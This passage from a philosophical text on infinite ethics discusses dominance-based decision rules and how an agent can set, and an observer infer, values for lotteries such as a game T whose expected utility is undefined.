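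The rule also makes a local decision depend on uncertainty about distant galaxies, which Tarsney admits is implausible at first sight. It permits either option in many cases where expected value clearly favors one. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to replace expected value entirely and suggests using dominance as a backup when expected values fail.

### Setting and observing the free values

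An agent does not need to value every possible lottery before she acts. When she meets one whose value does not follow from her earlier choices, she can assign it a value within the range that dominance allows and record that value for later decisions.

Small changes in probability may help Ana choose. She can ask how much she would pay to raise her chance of T by one percentage point, if she would otherwise get 0. If she would pay at most 0.07, this implies that she values T at 7. She can then check what this value commits her to. For example, the rest of the game after one tail must be worth 13 to her, so she must refuse 12 for it. If she would accept 12, she can lower her price and check again. She could also adopt a general rule, such as symmetry, and accept the value of 1/5 that it gives.

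Someone else could infer her value for T from the same trades. If she pays 0.05 for the extra percentage point, T is worth at least 5 to her, and if she refuses to pay 0.08, it is worth at most 8. Further offers would narrow the range, although an error of 0.001 in the price becomes an error of 0.1 in the value. Her choices between integrable lotteries would not help, and neither would choices in which T stays the same in every state. Each independent class of lotteries also needs its own test, so no finite set of choices could reveal all her values.

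Even a precise price for T could be misleading, because the agent who names it may doubt that anyone would pay the later prizes. T has an expected utility of about −665 if the payments stop after toss 20, and about 998 if they stop after toss 21. An agent who gives these cases probabilities of 59.6% and 40.4% would value the offer at about 7 by ordinary expected utility, without choosing any free value. To tell her apart from Ana, an observer would need to offer separate bets on when the payments will stop.
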